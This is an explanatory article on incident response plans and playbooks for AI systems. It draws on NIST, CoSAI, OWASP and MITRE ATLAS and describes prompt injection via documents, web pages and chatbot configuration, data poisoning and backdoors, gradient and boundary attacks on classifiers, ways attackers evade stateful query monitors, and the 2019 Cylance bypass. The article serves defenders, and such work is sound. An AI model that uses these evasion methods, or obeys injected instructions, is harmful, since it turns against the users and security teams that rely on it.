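# Planning in advance for known attacks on AI systems, and what such plans cannot anticipate

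## What is an incident response plan for an AI system?

An incident response plan is a document that sets out in advance who in an organisation will do what when someone attacks its computer systems. It specifies who may declare an emergency, who may switch off a service, who looks for the cause and how normal work resumes. Companies and public agencies have kept such plans for ordinary computer systems for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many of them use, first published on the subject in 1991. A plan for an AI system covers a machine-learning model, along with the data it learned from, the software that passes it inputs, the tools it can operate and the hardware it runs on.

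Researchers have catalogued many ways to attack AI systems. For a known attack, defenders can decide in advance how to detect it, prevent further harm and repair the damage. They cannot do this for an attack that nobody has described. Even for known attacks, how well defenders can prepare is less clear than it seems, because attackers change their methods.

### Incidents, plans and playbooks

Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST's guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an *event* as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An *adverse event* is one with bad consequences, whatever the cause, and can include a power cut. The term *incident* is narrower and covers only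 occurrences that, without lawful authority, harm or are about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that break the law or the organisation's own security rules.

An AI system loses confidentiality when outsiders obtain its training records or the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are learned in training and determine what the model does. It loses integrity when somebody alters the model, its data or its instructions so that it no longer behaves as its owner intended, and it loses availability when legitimate users cannot get an answer. Because the definition includes imminent harm, a tampered dataset that engineers find the day before training is already an incident.

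An incident response plan assigns duties to particular roles, based on a policy in which management defines terms and grants authority, for example to disconnect or shut down equipment. Many organisations write the procedures under the plan as *playbooks*, which are step-by-step instructions for one type of incident. Each action in a playbook is a countermeasure. Deleting planted records from a training set is a threat-specific countermeasure, useful against one known type of attack. Shutting a model down or rolling it back to an earlier saved version is a general countermeasure, which responders can take without knowing the cause.

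Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They advise organisations to document responses to the most common incidents and threats, and to keep procedures ready for vital tasks that an emergency may suddenly require, such as redeploying the platform users log in through.

### The phases of a response

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security guidance, has adapted the usual phases to AI. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) describes, among other attacks, planting fake reviews in a dataset to make a model favour certain products. Suppose a dishonest seller does this to an online shop whose recommendation model retrains every week on customer reviews.

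During preparation, long before the seller appears, the shop lists its models and datasets, decides who may take a model offline, saves a copy of each week's model and data, and writes a playbook for corrupted training data. Detection begins when monitoring software flags one brand for climbing the rankings unusually fast. An analyst then checks whether the product is simply popular, finds that most of the praise comes from accounts opened in the same week, and declares an incident.

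Containment comes next, because harm continues while the team investigates. The shop restores the model it used before the fake reviews arrived and suspends the weekly retraining. In the eradication phase, staff remove the cause by deleting the fake reviews, closing the accounts that posted them and training a new model on the cleaned data. In the recovery phase, they test that model, return it to service and watch it closely at first. Afterwards, the team records what happened and makes a change in response. It might, for example, hold reviews from new accounts until someone has checked them.

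In practice, the phases can interfere with each other. Restoring the old model at once protects customers, but it also alerts the seller, who may move to accounts the shop has not yet found. Nelson and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off between recovering quickly and observing the attacker for longer, and leave the choice to the organisation.

### The 2025 revision of NIST's guide

The 2012 edition of the guide presented the phases as a cycle, with lessons from one incident used to prepare for the next. According to Nelson and colleagues, this suited the time because incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team usually finished with one in a day or two. Incidents now come often and recovery can take weeks or months, so lessons shared only at the end come too late.

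The April 2025 revision therefore redefined the phases using NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk with six Functions. Govern covers policy and responsibilities, Identify covers knowledge of one's assets and risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover make up incident response itself. Lessons from all the Functions can feed into Improvement, a category within Identify, at any time.

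| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 guide |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

CoSAI defines each Function for AI. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may deploy new model weights; under Identify, it lists its datasets, models and prompts; under Protect, it encrypts saved models. The organisation can later use material from past incidents to train the next model to resist the same attack.

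In the revision, Nelson and colleagues also stopped explaining how to carry out each activity, because they judged that the details change too often and differ too much between technologies for one fixed publication. The guide recommends that organisations have playbooks for their most common threats. It doesn't cover what a playbook on corrupted training data should contain, so organisations have to look for that elsewhere, for instance in the samples that CoSAI publishes.

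### Attacks on AI, and harm from AI

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguished between the roles AI can play in an incident: the target of an attack, a deceiver (such as an attacker's tool for more convincing phishing or a defender's decoy), and a force-multiplier that runs an attack or helps to detect one. If a company falls for a phishing email written with a chatbot, its ordinary incident response plan applies, because nothing has happened to an AI system.

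At the same NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident. In an *AI cybersecurity incident*, an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, so AI is "the object". In an *AI-induced incident*, the use or failure of AI causes harm without such a compromise, and AI is "the subject".

A working definition for attacks on AI comes from the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, produced by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with companies. The definition resembles the one in NIST's guide but is broader, covering the AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, and the information stored on any of them. If an attacker tricks an AI assistant into forwarding its owner's mail, the theft counts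 under this definition even though the model is unharmed.

Raunak and Cihon listed six groups of attack under this heading. *Adversarial inputs* are designed to make a model misbehave. They include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. In CoSAI's illustration, a piece of tape on an 85 mph sign leads a car's software to read 35. Adversarial inputs also include prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in a web page or document that the model will read. Jailbreaks are prompts that users write to get a model to produce what its safeguards forbid.

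*Data poisoning* means planting or altering data that a model learns from or retrieves, to change the model's behaviour. The fake reviews are a crude example. A subtler attacker tries to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Two of the groups concern secrets. In *model theft*, an attacker copies a proprietary model, either by stealing the file of weights or by querying the model enough times to build an imitation from its answers. *Model inversion* reconstructs private training data from a model's responses. *Membership inference*, which Raunak and Cihon list alongside it, establishes only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging if the data came from a clinic's patients.

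In a *supply-chain compromise*, the attacker tampers with models, datasets, hardware or firmware before they reach the organisation that uses them. In an *infrastructure compromise*, the attacker breaks into the cloud service, local device or specialised chips that the AI system runs on.

These groups overlap because some describe how an attacker gets in and others describe what the attacker does once inside. If a company unknowingly downloads a poisoned dataset, the incident is both data poisoning and a supply-chain compromise, and responders may need both playbooks.

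The category of AI-induced incidents includes misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help create a bioweapon, and malfunction, such as invented facts, encouragement of a user's delusions, or an operational failure in critical infrastructure. Raunak and Cihon also include training an uncensored model on another model's outputs. In a company's logs, this could look much like an attempt to steal the model by querying it. Which category an incident belongs to depends partly on the other party's intent, which responders often do not know in the first hours.

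### What is different about an AI incident

Raunak and Cihon asked on one of their slides whether incidents involving AI systems were "any different" from those that existing guidance covers. Some are not. If someone steals the password to a server that holds a model, responders follow the usual steps. They revoke the password, find out what the intruder touched, and rebuild whatever they can no longer trust. Responding is harder when the problem lies in what a model has learned or in the input it has just processed.

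An investigator can look for a malicious file or a faulty line of code in ordinary software and compare the program with a clean copy, but cannot read a model's weights the way they read code. After a poisoning attack, the weights may be exactly what the training run produced, and no server may show signs of a break-in, because the bad data was in documents that the developer collected months earlier. Deleting those documents does not change a model already trained on them, so the developer has to retrain it or go back to an older version. To choose the right version, the developer needs to know when the bad data arrived.

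Incidents with language models are also hard to reproduce. A language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a harmless answer now and a harmful one a minute later. An image classifier normally involves no such randomness, so it will misclassify a saved picture the same way again. A language model's answer also depends on the operator's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents the model retrieved and the model version. An outside provider may have replaced that version since, and the attacker may have taken down the web page that carried the injection. An organisation that did not log these things at the time may never find out what happened.

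Even when everything else stays fixed, an analyst can miss a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose a certain prompt produces a leak in one run out of a hundred. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent runs is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 0.37 for a hundred runs. An analyst who tests a user's complaint a hundred times therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that it is unfounded. To bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 per cent, the analyst needs 299 runs.

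The same calculation limits what a team can claim about a repair. After about 300 clean runs, the team can be fairly confident that the failure rate for that prompt, under those conditions, is below 1 per cent, but it has learned little about how the model handles a reworded prompt. Backdoors are even harder to rule out, because a model that still contains one will pass any number of tests that leave out the trigger. CoSAI recommends checking performance, safety and compliance before a repaired model goes back into service, including tests of robustness and bias. These checks are well worth doing, but they can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

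### How officials came to ask for attack-specific measures

The European Union wrote particular attacks into law in its AI Act of 2024. Article 15(5) covers high-risk AI systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. These verbs resemble the phases of incident response. However, Article 15(5) sets no standard for how well the measures must work, and "where appropriate" gives providers considerable discretion.

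The duty also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, a year later than Digital Policy Alert had recorded. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

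American officials have relied on guidance. The JCDC playbook mainly covers how companies and government voluntarily share information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The White House went further in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on federal capacity for AI incident response. The plan called for the public and private sectors to include AI in their existing response doctrine. NIST would work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment such as "fly-away kits", the portable gear that responders take to a site, and CISA would revise its general incident playbooks to cover AI-specific risks. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, from the think tank R Street Institute, explains that agencies' security chiefs would also have to coordinate with their AI and privacy officials. The goals are nonbinding, as the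 law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*.

The May 2026 workshop grew out of that task. NIST brought in incident responders from companies such as CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services, and plans to use the results to update its guidelines. Raunak and Cihon announced separate work on each of their categories: revised cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

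## What does a playbook for a known attack contain?

CoSAI's framework of 27 October 2025 divides a playbook into six parts. A bank whose AI assistant reads customers' emails and drafts replies could fill them in for prompt injection as follows.

- Incident type: a clear description of the incident. The bank might write "text in an incoming email that makes the assistant follow the sender's instructions".
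- Detection: the alerts and reporting channels through which the bank would learn of the incident, such as an automatic scan of incoming mail or a customer's complaint.
- Triage and severity: criteria for judging how serious the incident is, and the people to notify. A reply in an odd tone is less urgent than one containing another customer's account number.
- Containment: a checklist of immediate actions. Staff might remove the assistant's ability to send mail while letting it go on drafting.
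- Eradication and recovery: the technical steps for fixing the problem and restoring the system. The bank deletes the email from every store the assistant searches, improves the scan that missed it, and tests the assistant before giving back its access.
- Communication: message templates, approved in advance, for people inside and outside the bank.

Communication needs preparation because the law may require a report while engineers are still working out what happened. CoSAI points out that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, and that the European Union has separate rules for personal data, financial institutions and critical infrastructure. A bank with customers in several places may need several different messages within days.

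### Playbooks that software can run

A playbook can be a page of text that somebody reads and follows, but CoSAI wrote its samples in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations). This format lets organisations exchange playbooks and have software carry out some of the steps. The standards body OASIS published the current rules, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, in November 2023. In this format, a playbook is a structured text file in which each step has an identifier and usually points to the next step.

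There are eight types of step. A *start* step and an *end* step mark where the procedure begins and finishes. An *action* step contains the commands to carry out. A *playbook-action* step runs another playbook, and a *parallel* step runs several branches at once, for example when network staff and desktop staff investigate at the same time. The other three depend on conditions. An *if-condition* step chooses between two branches, a *switch-condition* step chooses among several, and a *while-condition* step repeats steps while a condition holds.

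Every action step must include a list of commands and name an "agent", CACAO's term for the person or software that carries them out. A command may be a script, a request to a firewall or an instruction to staff. In one of OASIS's examples, a person has 60 seconds to disconnect some machines from the network, and the next step depends on whether they succeed. A playbook can therefore include what to do if a countermeasure fails, which is easy to forget when writing a checklist.

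OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can run them, because systems differ. When the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) announced its framework, it described the sample playbooks as "immediately usable", but software that follows OASIS's rules cannot run them as written. The prompt-injection sample branches using a step type called "decision", which CACAO does not have, and its actions lack the required commands and agent. The training-data sample contains commands but names no agent to carry them out. Security teams can still use both as outlines.

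### Two sample playbooks

The sample playbook for prompt injection begins with software that checks the user's input, any retrieved documents and the AI agent's configuration for wordings that attackers have used before. If nothing matches, the playbook ends. Otherwise, the next step depends on where the matching text came from. The playbook's three branches correspond to the three routes by which researchers manipulated ChatGPT in a case study that CoSAI summarises.

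One route was the user's own input. The researchers hid text in a document, which led ChatGPT to write a favourable academic review of it. In the sample, responders handle such an injection by temporarily suspending the user's session and having a person review the prompts. The researchers also planted text on a web page, which led ChatGPT to promote a fictional product when it searched the web. For this route, responders check the retrieved documents more strictly, rank them again or remove content from them. Finally, the researchers put hidden instructions in the configuration of a custom chatbot, which then kept recommending one brand of shoes. In this case, responders take the agent offline and start a security review. All three branches end with an alert to the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, and an entry in the incident log.

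The sample playbook for training-data poisoning is shorter. A notebook, a file of code that an analyst can run and annotate, checks the training set for unusual labels and shifts in the overall pattern of the data. CoSAI counts a data point as anomalous if it scores above 0.85. A person then compares the results with known patterns of poisoning, such as the signs of a backdoor, and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook has no further steps, even if poisoning seems likely.

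| Part of a playbook | Prompt-injection sample | Training-data sample |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | Injection through user input, retrieved content or agent configuration | Anomalies and possible poisoning in a training set |
| Detection | Scan for known templates | Scan for anomalies, then human review |
| Triage and severity | Sorts by route, without criteria for severity | Fixed severity score, without criteria |
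| Containment | Suspend the session or disable the agent | None |
| Eradication and recovery | Filter or re-rank documents; no steps for restoring service | None |
| Communication | Alert to the security operations centre | None |

In the prompt-injection sample, suspending the session may be enough if the scan runs before the model reads the text. If the scan runs an hour later, the bank's assistant may already have sent out account details, and the sample has no step for checking what the assistant sent, finding out which tools it used or changing the passwords it could see. Re-ranking a document for one user may also leave it in the database, where the assistant can retrieve it for the next user. The sample has no conditions for lifting a suspension or putting a disabled agent back into service, so responders would have to invent them during the incident.

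CoSAI's own case study also gives a reason to doubt the scan. The researchers phrased their instructions as helpful guidance, and the instructions passed the model's safety filters. A search for known templates would catch reused wording but could easily miss new wording.

The brevity of the training-data sample is partly justified, because CoSAI labels it a detection playbook. OASIS distinguishes detection playbooks from mitigation playbooks, which limit the harm, and remediation playbooks, which repair it. A team could link playbooks of different types with a playbook-action step. However, CoSAI's six samples include no follow-up playbook for poisoned training data, although the Coalition's announcement said that each playbook included containment and recovery. The sample's printed steps also don't pass the 0.85 threshold to the notebook, so whoever adapts the sample has to write code that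 applies it. They also have to check that 0.85 is a sensible value for their own data.

Other samples in the library go further. When an attacker has planted false entries in an AI agent's long-term memory, CoSAI tells responders to isolate the affected session, analyse the entries, delete or relabel them and, if the attack affected the agent's planning, reset or retrain the agent. Only the sample about stolen cloud credentials, the one least specific to AI, includes a step for notifying regulators and customers.

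### From a list of attacks to a list of countermeasures

A team writing its own playbook can look for possible countermeasures to each attack in ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS describes techniques for attacking AI systems and pairs them with mitigations. The Coalition for Secure AI applied ATLAS to five common system designs, from a basic language-model application to an AI agent that retrieves documents. For each design, the coalition identified which techniques threaten which components and suggested mitigations.

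The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the security organisation OWASP, groups ATLAS techniques by the layer of the system where they occur: the code and pipelines that build and serve the model, the model itself, its live inputs and outputs, and the surrounding infrastructure. This grouping helps an analyst who begins with a symptom. If a chatbot starts to disclose internal documents, for example, the problem has appeared in the live inputs and outputs, so the analyst can check the techniques for that layer first.

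A playbook needs more than a technique paired with a mitigation. It must also specify what triggers the response, who carries it out and in what order. Many mitigations are safeguards that an organisation should have in place before any attack. For example, limiting the number of queries per user slows down someone who is trying to copy a model from its answers. OWASP turns this into an incident procedure by having responders throttle or temporarily disable accounts with abnormal query volumes, using limits that take account of the frequency and type of queries.

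Teams that combine these documents should look up techniques in ATLAS itself. CoSAI labels prompt injection AT1070 in its case studies, while OWASP's identifiers look like AML.T0051, so an analyst who searched one document for an identifier from the other would find nothing.

OWASP's guide is broader than CoSAI's samples, with separate chapters for attacks on an organisation's own AI systems, its supply chain and outside model providers. It is less like a program, because it offers specific alert rules, time limits and staff roles but leaves each organisation to assemble them into procedures. A team could reasonably take the sequence of steps from CoSAI and many of the missing numbers from OWASP.

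### What should start the playbook

A playbook has to state which observation will start the response. Alarms made for ordinary computer systems may not go off during an attack on an AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an attacker who gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other successful request. OWASP therefore suggests rules based on the model's inputs and outputs, and pairs each rule with an automatic action.

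| Observation | Suspected cause | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 failed content checks from one network address in ten minutes | Prompt injection | Suspend the access key and notify the person on call |
| Output that matches the pattern of a password or other secret | Disclosure of sensitive information | Block the response and replace the credentials |
| Transfer of a large model file out of the network | Model theft | Stop outgoing traffic and open an incident ticket |
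| Use of a rare plugin after a prompt that resembles code | Plugin abuse | Make the user log in again and record the session |

OWASP recommends linking each alert to a procedure that names the person on call and covers evidence gathering and the first hour's work. OWASP's *Input threats* adds that the organisation can document when to respond to a detection automatically, based on the detection's confidence level, the type of threat and the potential harm.

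Confidence in an alarm depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In an illustrative case, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary requests. That gives 95 true alarms and, from the 999,900 ordinary requests, 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

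or less than 1 per cent. If an analyst needed two minutes for each alarm, checking a day's alarms would take about 336 hours, which is a full day's work for 42 people.

Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, about 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false. Reducing false alarms is far more useful. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 10,500.

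One way to get closer to that is to require two signals before raising an alert. OWASP gives the example of an alert that needs both a 20 per cent fall in the model's confidence and a threefold rise in unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the illustrative service added a second detector with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first's. If both had to fire, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain each day, so nearly half would be real. But the service would miss about ten attacks a day instead of five. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, since a harmless but unusual prompt may well trigger both detectors.

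OWASP's rule takes effect only after 50 failed checks in ten minutes. If the checks wrongly failed 1 per cent of ordinary requests, a legitimate user would have to send about 5,000 requests in that time to reach the limit, so suspending the access key automatically is fairly safe. But an attacker whose first prompt succeeds will never trigger the rule. Suspending a session after a single match, as in CoSAI's sample, could catch that attacker, but with a detector as error-prone as the illustrative one, it could also interrupt thousands of legitimate sessions a day. Exact matching against known attacks should cause fewer false alarms, but a team would want to measure the rate on its own traffic before suspending anyone automatically.

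### Who may take the model offline

Once an alarm looks credible, someone needs the authority to act on it. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does this, legal and compliance staff advise, and the communications team is told. OWASP assigns the decision about a rollback or a kill switch (a control that shuts the system down at once) to a model governance lead, who also checks the model's documentation and versions. An organisation can choose either arrangement, but if it copies both without reconciling them, two people may each wait for the other to decide.

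The decision may have to come quickly. OWASP's example targets for a critical incident allow less than 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Reaching a lawyer at night could take all 15 minutes, so a plan might let the on-call engineer shut the system down before consulting one. The four-hour target also limits the choice of repair, because a developer who needs weeks to retrain a large model can meet it only by restoring a saved version that the attack did not affect, if one exists.

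These targets apply only to the most severe incidents, so the way an organisation measures severity also matters. OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, including the effects on the system's function and on data, and uses the highest score for the whole incident. An incident with scores of 2, 4, 1, 1 and 2 is therefore critical, although the average is only 2. This rule prevents low scores on other dimensions from hiding a serious data leak, but it also means that more incidents count as critical, which puts more pressure on the people on call.

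A company that rents a model from a provider can disconnect its own application, but it cannot switch off the model for other customers. CoSAI recommends that contracts specify who does what during an incident. OWASP advises large organisations to agree with their cloud providers in advance on how to isolate a model quickly.

Whoever holds the authority still has to judge how sure to be before using it. A simple calculation can help. In a second illustrative case, an outage costs $20,000 an hour, investigators need one hour, and an attack that continues would cost $500,000. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. The expected cost of leaving the service on is *p* × $500,000, and the cost of stopping it is $20,000. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

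*p* × 500,000 > 20,000, or *p* > 0.04.

The company should stop the service once the probability of an attack exceeds 4 per cent. Staff who will have to explain the outage to customers are likely to wait for much stronger evidence, so it helps if management has agreed to the figure beforehand.

If the investigation takes five hours, the outage costs $100,000 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If the attacker has already taken some of the data and stopping would prevent only half the loss, the threshold for a one-hour outage doubles to 8 per cent. The loss is usually the hardest figure to estimate, particularly when the damage is to people whose medical records have leaked.

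Partial measures have a lower threshold because they cost less. If disabling an AI agent's tools costs $2,000 an hour and prevents the same loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above 0.4 per cent. An alarm from the detector in the earlier example, with a 0.94 per cent chance of being real, would justify disabling the tools but not a full shutdown, which requires 4 per cent. But at 10,000 alarms a day, disabling the tools at every alarm would keep them off permanently, so a cost threshold for each alarm works only after a company has made false alarms rare.

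### What to copy before containment

Containment can destroy evidence investigators need to find the cause. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies first, writing down each containment action, and keeping a record of who has handled the copies. CoSAI's containment measures depend on the type of system, so what to copy does too.

For a chatbot that remembers past conversations, CoSAI's measures include resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history. That history may be the only record of the planted instruction, so responders should save it first. For a system that retrieves documents, the measures include quarantining the data source, and responders need a copy of the vector database, which the system searches for passages with similar meaning. For an AI agent, the measures include disabling its tools. This is less likely to erase anything, but to establish what the agent did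 before they stopped it, responders still need a log of the tools it used and the instructions it gave them.

CoSAI also lists copies of the model's weights as evidence. Copying a large model's weights can take a long time, but in most deployed systems the weights do not change between requests. A developer that keeps a copy of each release, with a checksum to show that nobody has altered it, therefore already has this evidence. The weights do change in a model that keeps learning from its users, and OWASP advises responders to take a snapshot of such a model.

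Copying everything first may conflict with the 15-minute target. An engineer can ease this conflict by writing and testing a script in advance that saves the memory, the database and the recent logs with one command. If staff see data leaving the network, they will have to cut the connection before the copies are complete. They can still suspend the system and leave its memory in place so investigators can examine it later.

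Some evidence exists only if the organisation recorded it before the incident. For a language model, that includes the text of prompts, but OWASP notes that storing prompts raises privacy concerns because users type confidential information into them. CoSAI advises organisations to decide at the design stage what data to retain. A company that deletes all prompts after seven days limits what a thief could steal from its logs, but it will have no prompt to examine if a customer reports an injection ten days after it happened.

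## What can be prepared for inputs that fool classifiers, and for stolen models?

Saved queries are especially useful against adversarial examples, because an attacker usually has to try thousands of inputs before one fools the model. The input that works may look like any other picture, but the logs also contain the failed attempts that came before it. An attacker with a copy of the model can make those attempts privately, where the defender can't log them, so a plan for fooled classifiers also has to cover stolen models.

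### How attackers find an adversarial example

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) count a mislabelled input as an adversarial example only if it differs from a natural input *x* by less than some limit ε. The limit must be small enough that a picture of a dog still shows a dog after the alteration.

Finding such an input is much like training in reverse. A classifier's loss, ℓ, measures how wrong its answer is, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the change δ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

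maximise ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with the size of δ below ε,

where *f* is the classifier and *y* is the correct label. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the loss rises fastest. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in that direction, recalculates and repeats.

Tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier because their effects can add up. A simplified classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 brightness values in a small colour picture by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 and add the results. If someone raises or lowers each value by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects add up. The total then moves by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.61, about 55 times as far.

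An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different versions of a picture and comparing the answers. The boundary attack starts with a picture that the model already puts in the wrong class. The attacker changes it step by step to look more like the picture they want to disguise, checking after each step that the model still gives a wrong label. Attackers can also train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, because an input that fools one model often fools another built for the same task.

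| What the attacker has | How the search works | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Calculates the gradient on a private machine | Nothing until the attacker uses the result |
| Access to the model's answers | Sends many similar queries | Thousands of near-identical inputs |
| Similar training data | Attacks a substitute model | A few queries, perhaps only one |

### Spotting the search

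Chen and colleagues built a monitor to detect the second kind of attacker in the table, who relies on queries. It converts each incoming picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. It then measures the average distance from the new picture's list to the 50 closest lists from the same account. If that distance is too small, the monitor raises an alarm and the service cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary training pictures would trigger an alarm.

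In tests on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, two attacks eventually succeeded every time. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while an attack that estimates the gradient needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Each attack set off about one alarm for every 51 queries. The monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each alarm, so it detected these attacks almost as soon as it could.

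This kind of monitoring raises the attacker's costs. The boundary attack would need 288 accounts to make one adversarial picture, which would cost about $576 if every new account required a $2 phone number. But an attacker who can open accounts for almost nothing will open all 288, or spread the queries so thinly that no account reaches 50. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the per-account design for this. Its own monitor compares each query with those from all users and rejects any that are too similar, so opening more accounts doesn't help.

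This defence looked strong until 2023, when Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used the monitors' rejections to work out which queries would pass. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* reports that this raised the success rate of attacks from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent on several datasets. A playbook can reduce what an attacker learns from each response. Chen and colleagues had already suggested waiting for a random number of queries after an alarm before banning the account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused it. The drawback is that the attacker gets answers to those extra queries.

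Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) propose a more recent design in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Security cameras also send long runs of near-identical pictures, which a similarity monitor can mistake for an attack. Their detector therefore has a second stage that tracks how the model's confidence changes over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence values follow a pattern that the researchers expect ordinary camera footage to lack. The detector found up to 100 per cent of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier detector. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack.

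Even 6 per cent is too many false alarms for a service that cancels accounts automatically. Lee and colleagues list account bans, reports to the authorities and forensic investigation as possible follow-ups, but a service could start with a milder response, such as slowing the account down. It could also stop returning confidence scores, which make the gradient easier to estimate. But the boundary attack needs only the label, so withholding scores won't stop a patient attacker.

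### From the alarm to the repair

While staff investigate, the service can send suspicious inputs to a second model or to a person. The second model should work differently from the first, because two neural networks trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake. A list of fixed rules could serve as the second check for a malware scanner, and a doctor could do so for a medical classifier. Human review takes staff time, so the plan should specify how many cases staff can review a day and what happens to the rest.

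Next, the team saves the suspicious inputs. Chen and colleagues stored only the short lists of numbers, partly to protect users' privacy. Engineers can use these lists to recognise a repeated query, but they need the pictures themselves to retrain the classifier. One compromise is to store only the lists until an account triggers an alarm, then start saving that account's full inputs.

The usual repair is adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes this method as promising but lists three drawbacks: heavy computation, limited protection and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Engineers who retrain a model after an incident therefore need to test it on ordinary data as well as on the attack.

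Replaying the saved inputs is a necessary but weak test, because the model has just been trained on them. The team also needs to search for new inputs that fool the retrained model. Even then, a failed search shows only that one particular attack found nothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

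MITRE's ATLAS catalogue documents how one vendor handled an attack like this. CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as harmless or malicious. On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it. Its researchers had studied a copy of the software on their own machines and found that the model gave great weight to certain text inside a file. Some of that text came from a popular video game that the vendor had put on a list of exceptions.

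Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that adding such text to a malicious program could disguise it without changing how it worked. Cylance's software scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless, and the added text moved one well-known hacking tool from −852 to +999. The method fooled the software on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a sample of 384.

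The vendor could not begin with the usual steps of noticing a stream of similar queries and restricting the account behind them, because the researchers ran their search on their own copy. It learned of the problem when everyone else did. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, announced a repair on 21 July, three days later. The company added checks for tampering to the part of the software that reads a file, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It repaired the cloud-based scoring service first and promised to update the software on customers' computers within days.

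BlackBerry also disputed the word "universal", saying that the method bypassed only one component of the product and only in some circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of software vulnerabilities, recorded that Cylance's internal tests had produced a working bypass 50 per cent of the time. CERT's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) noted that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate.

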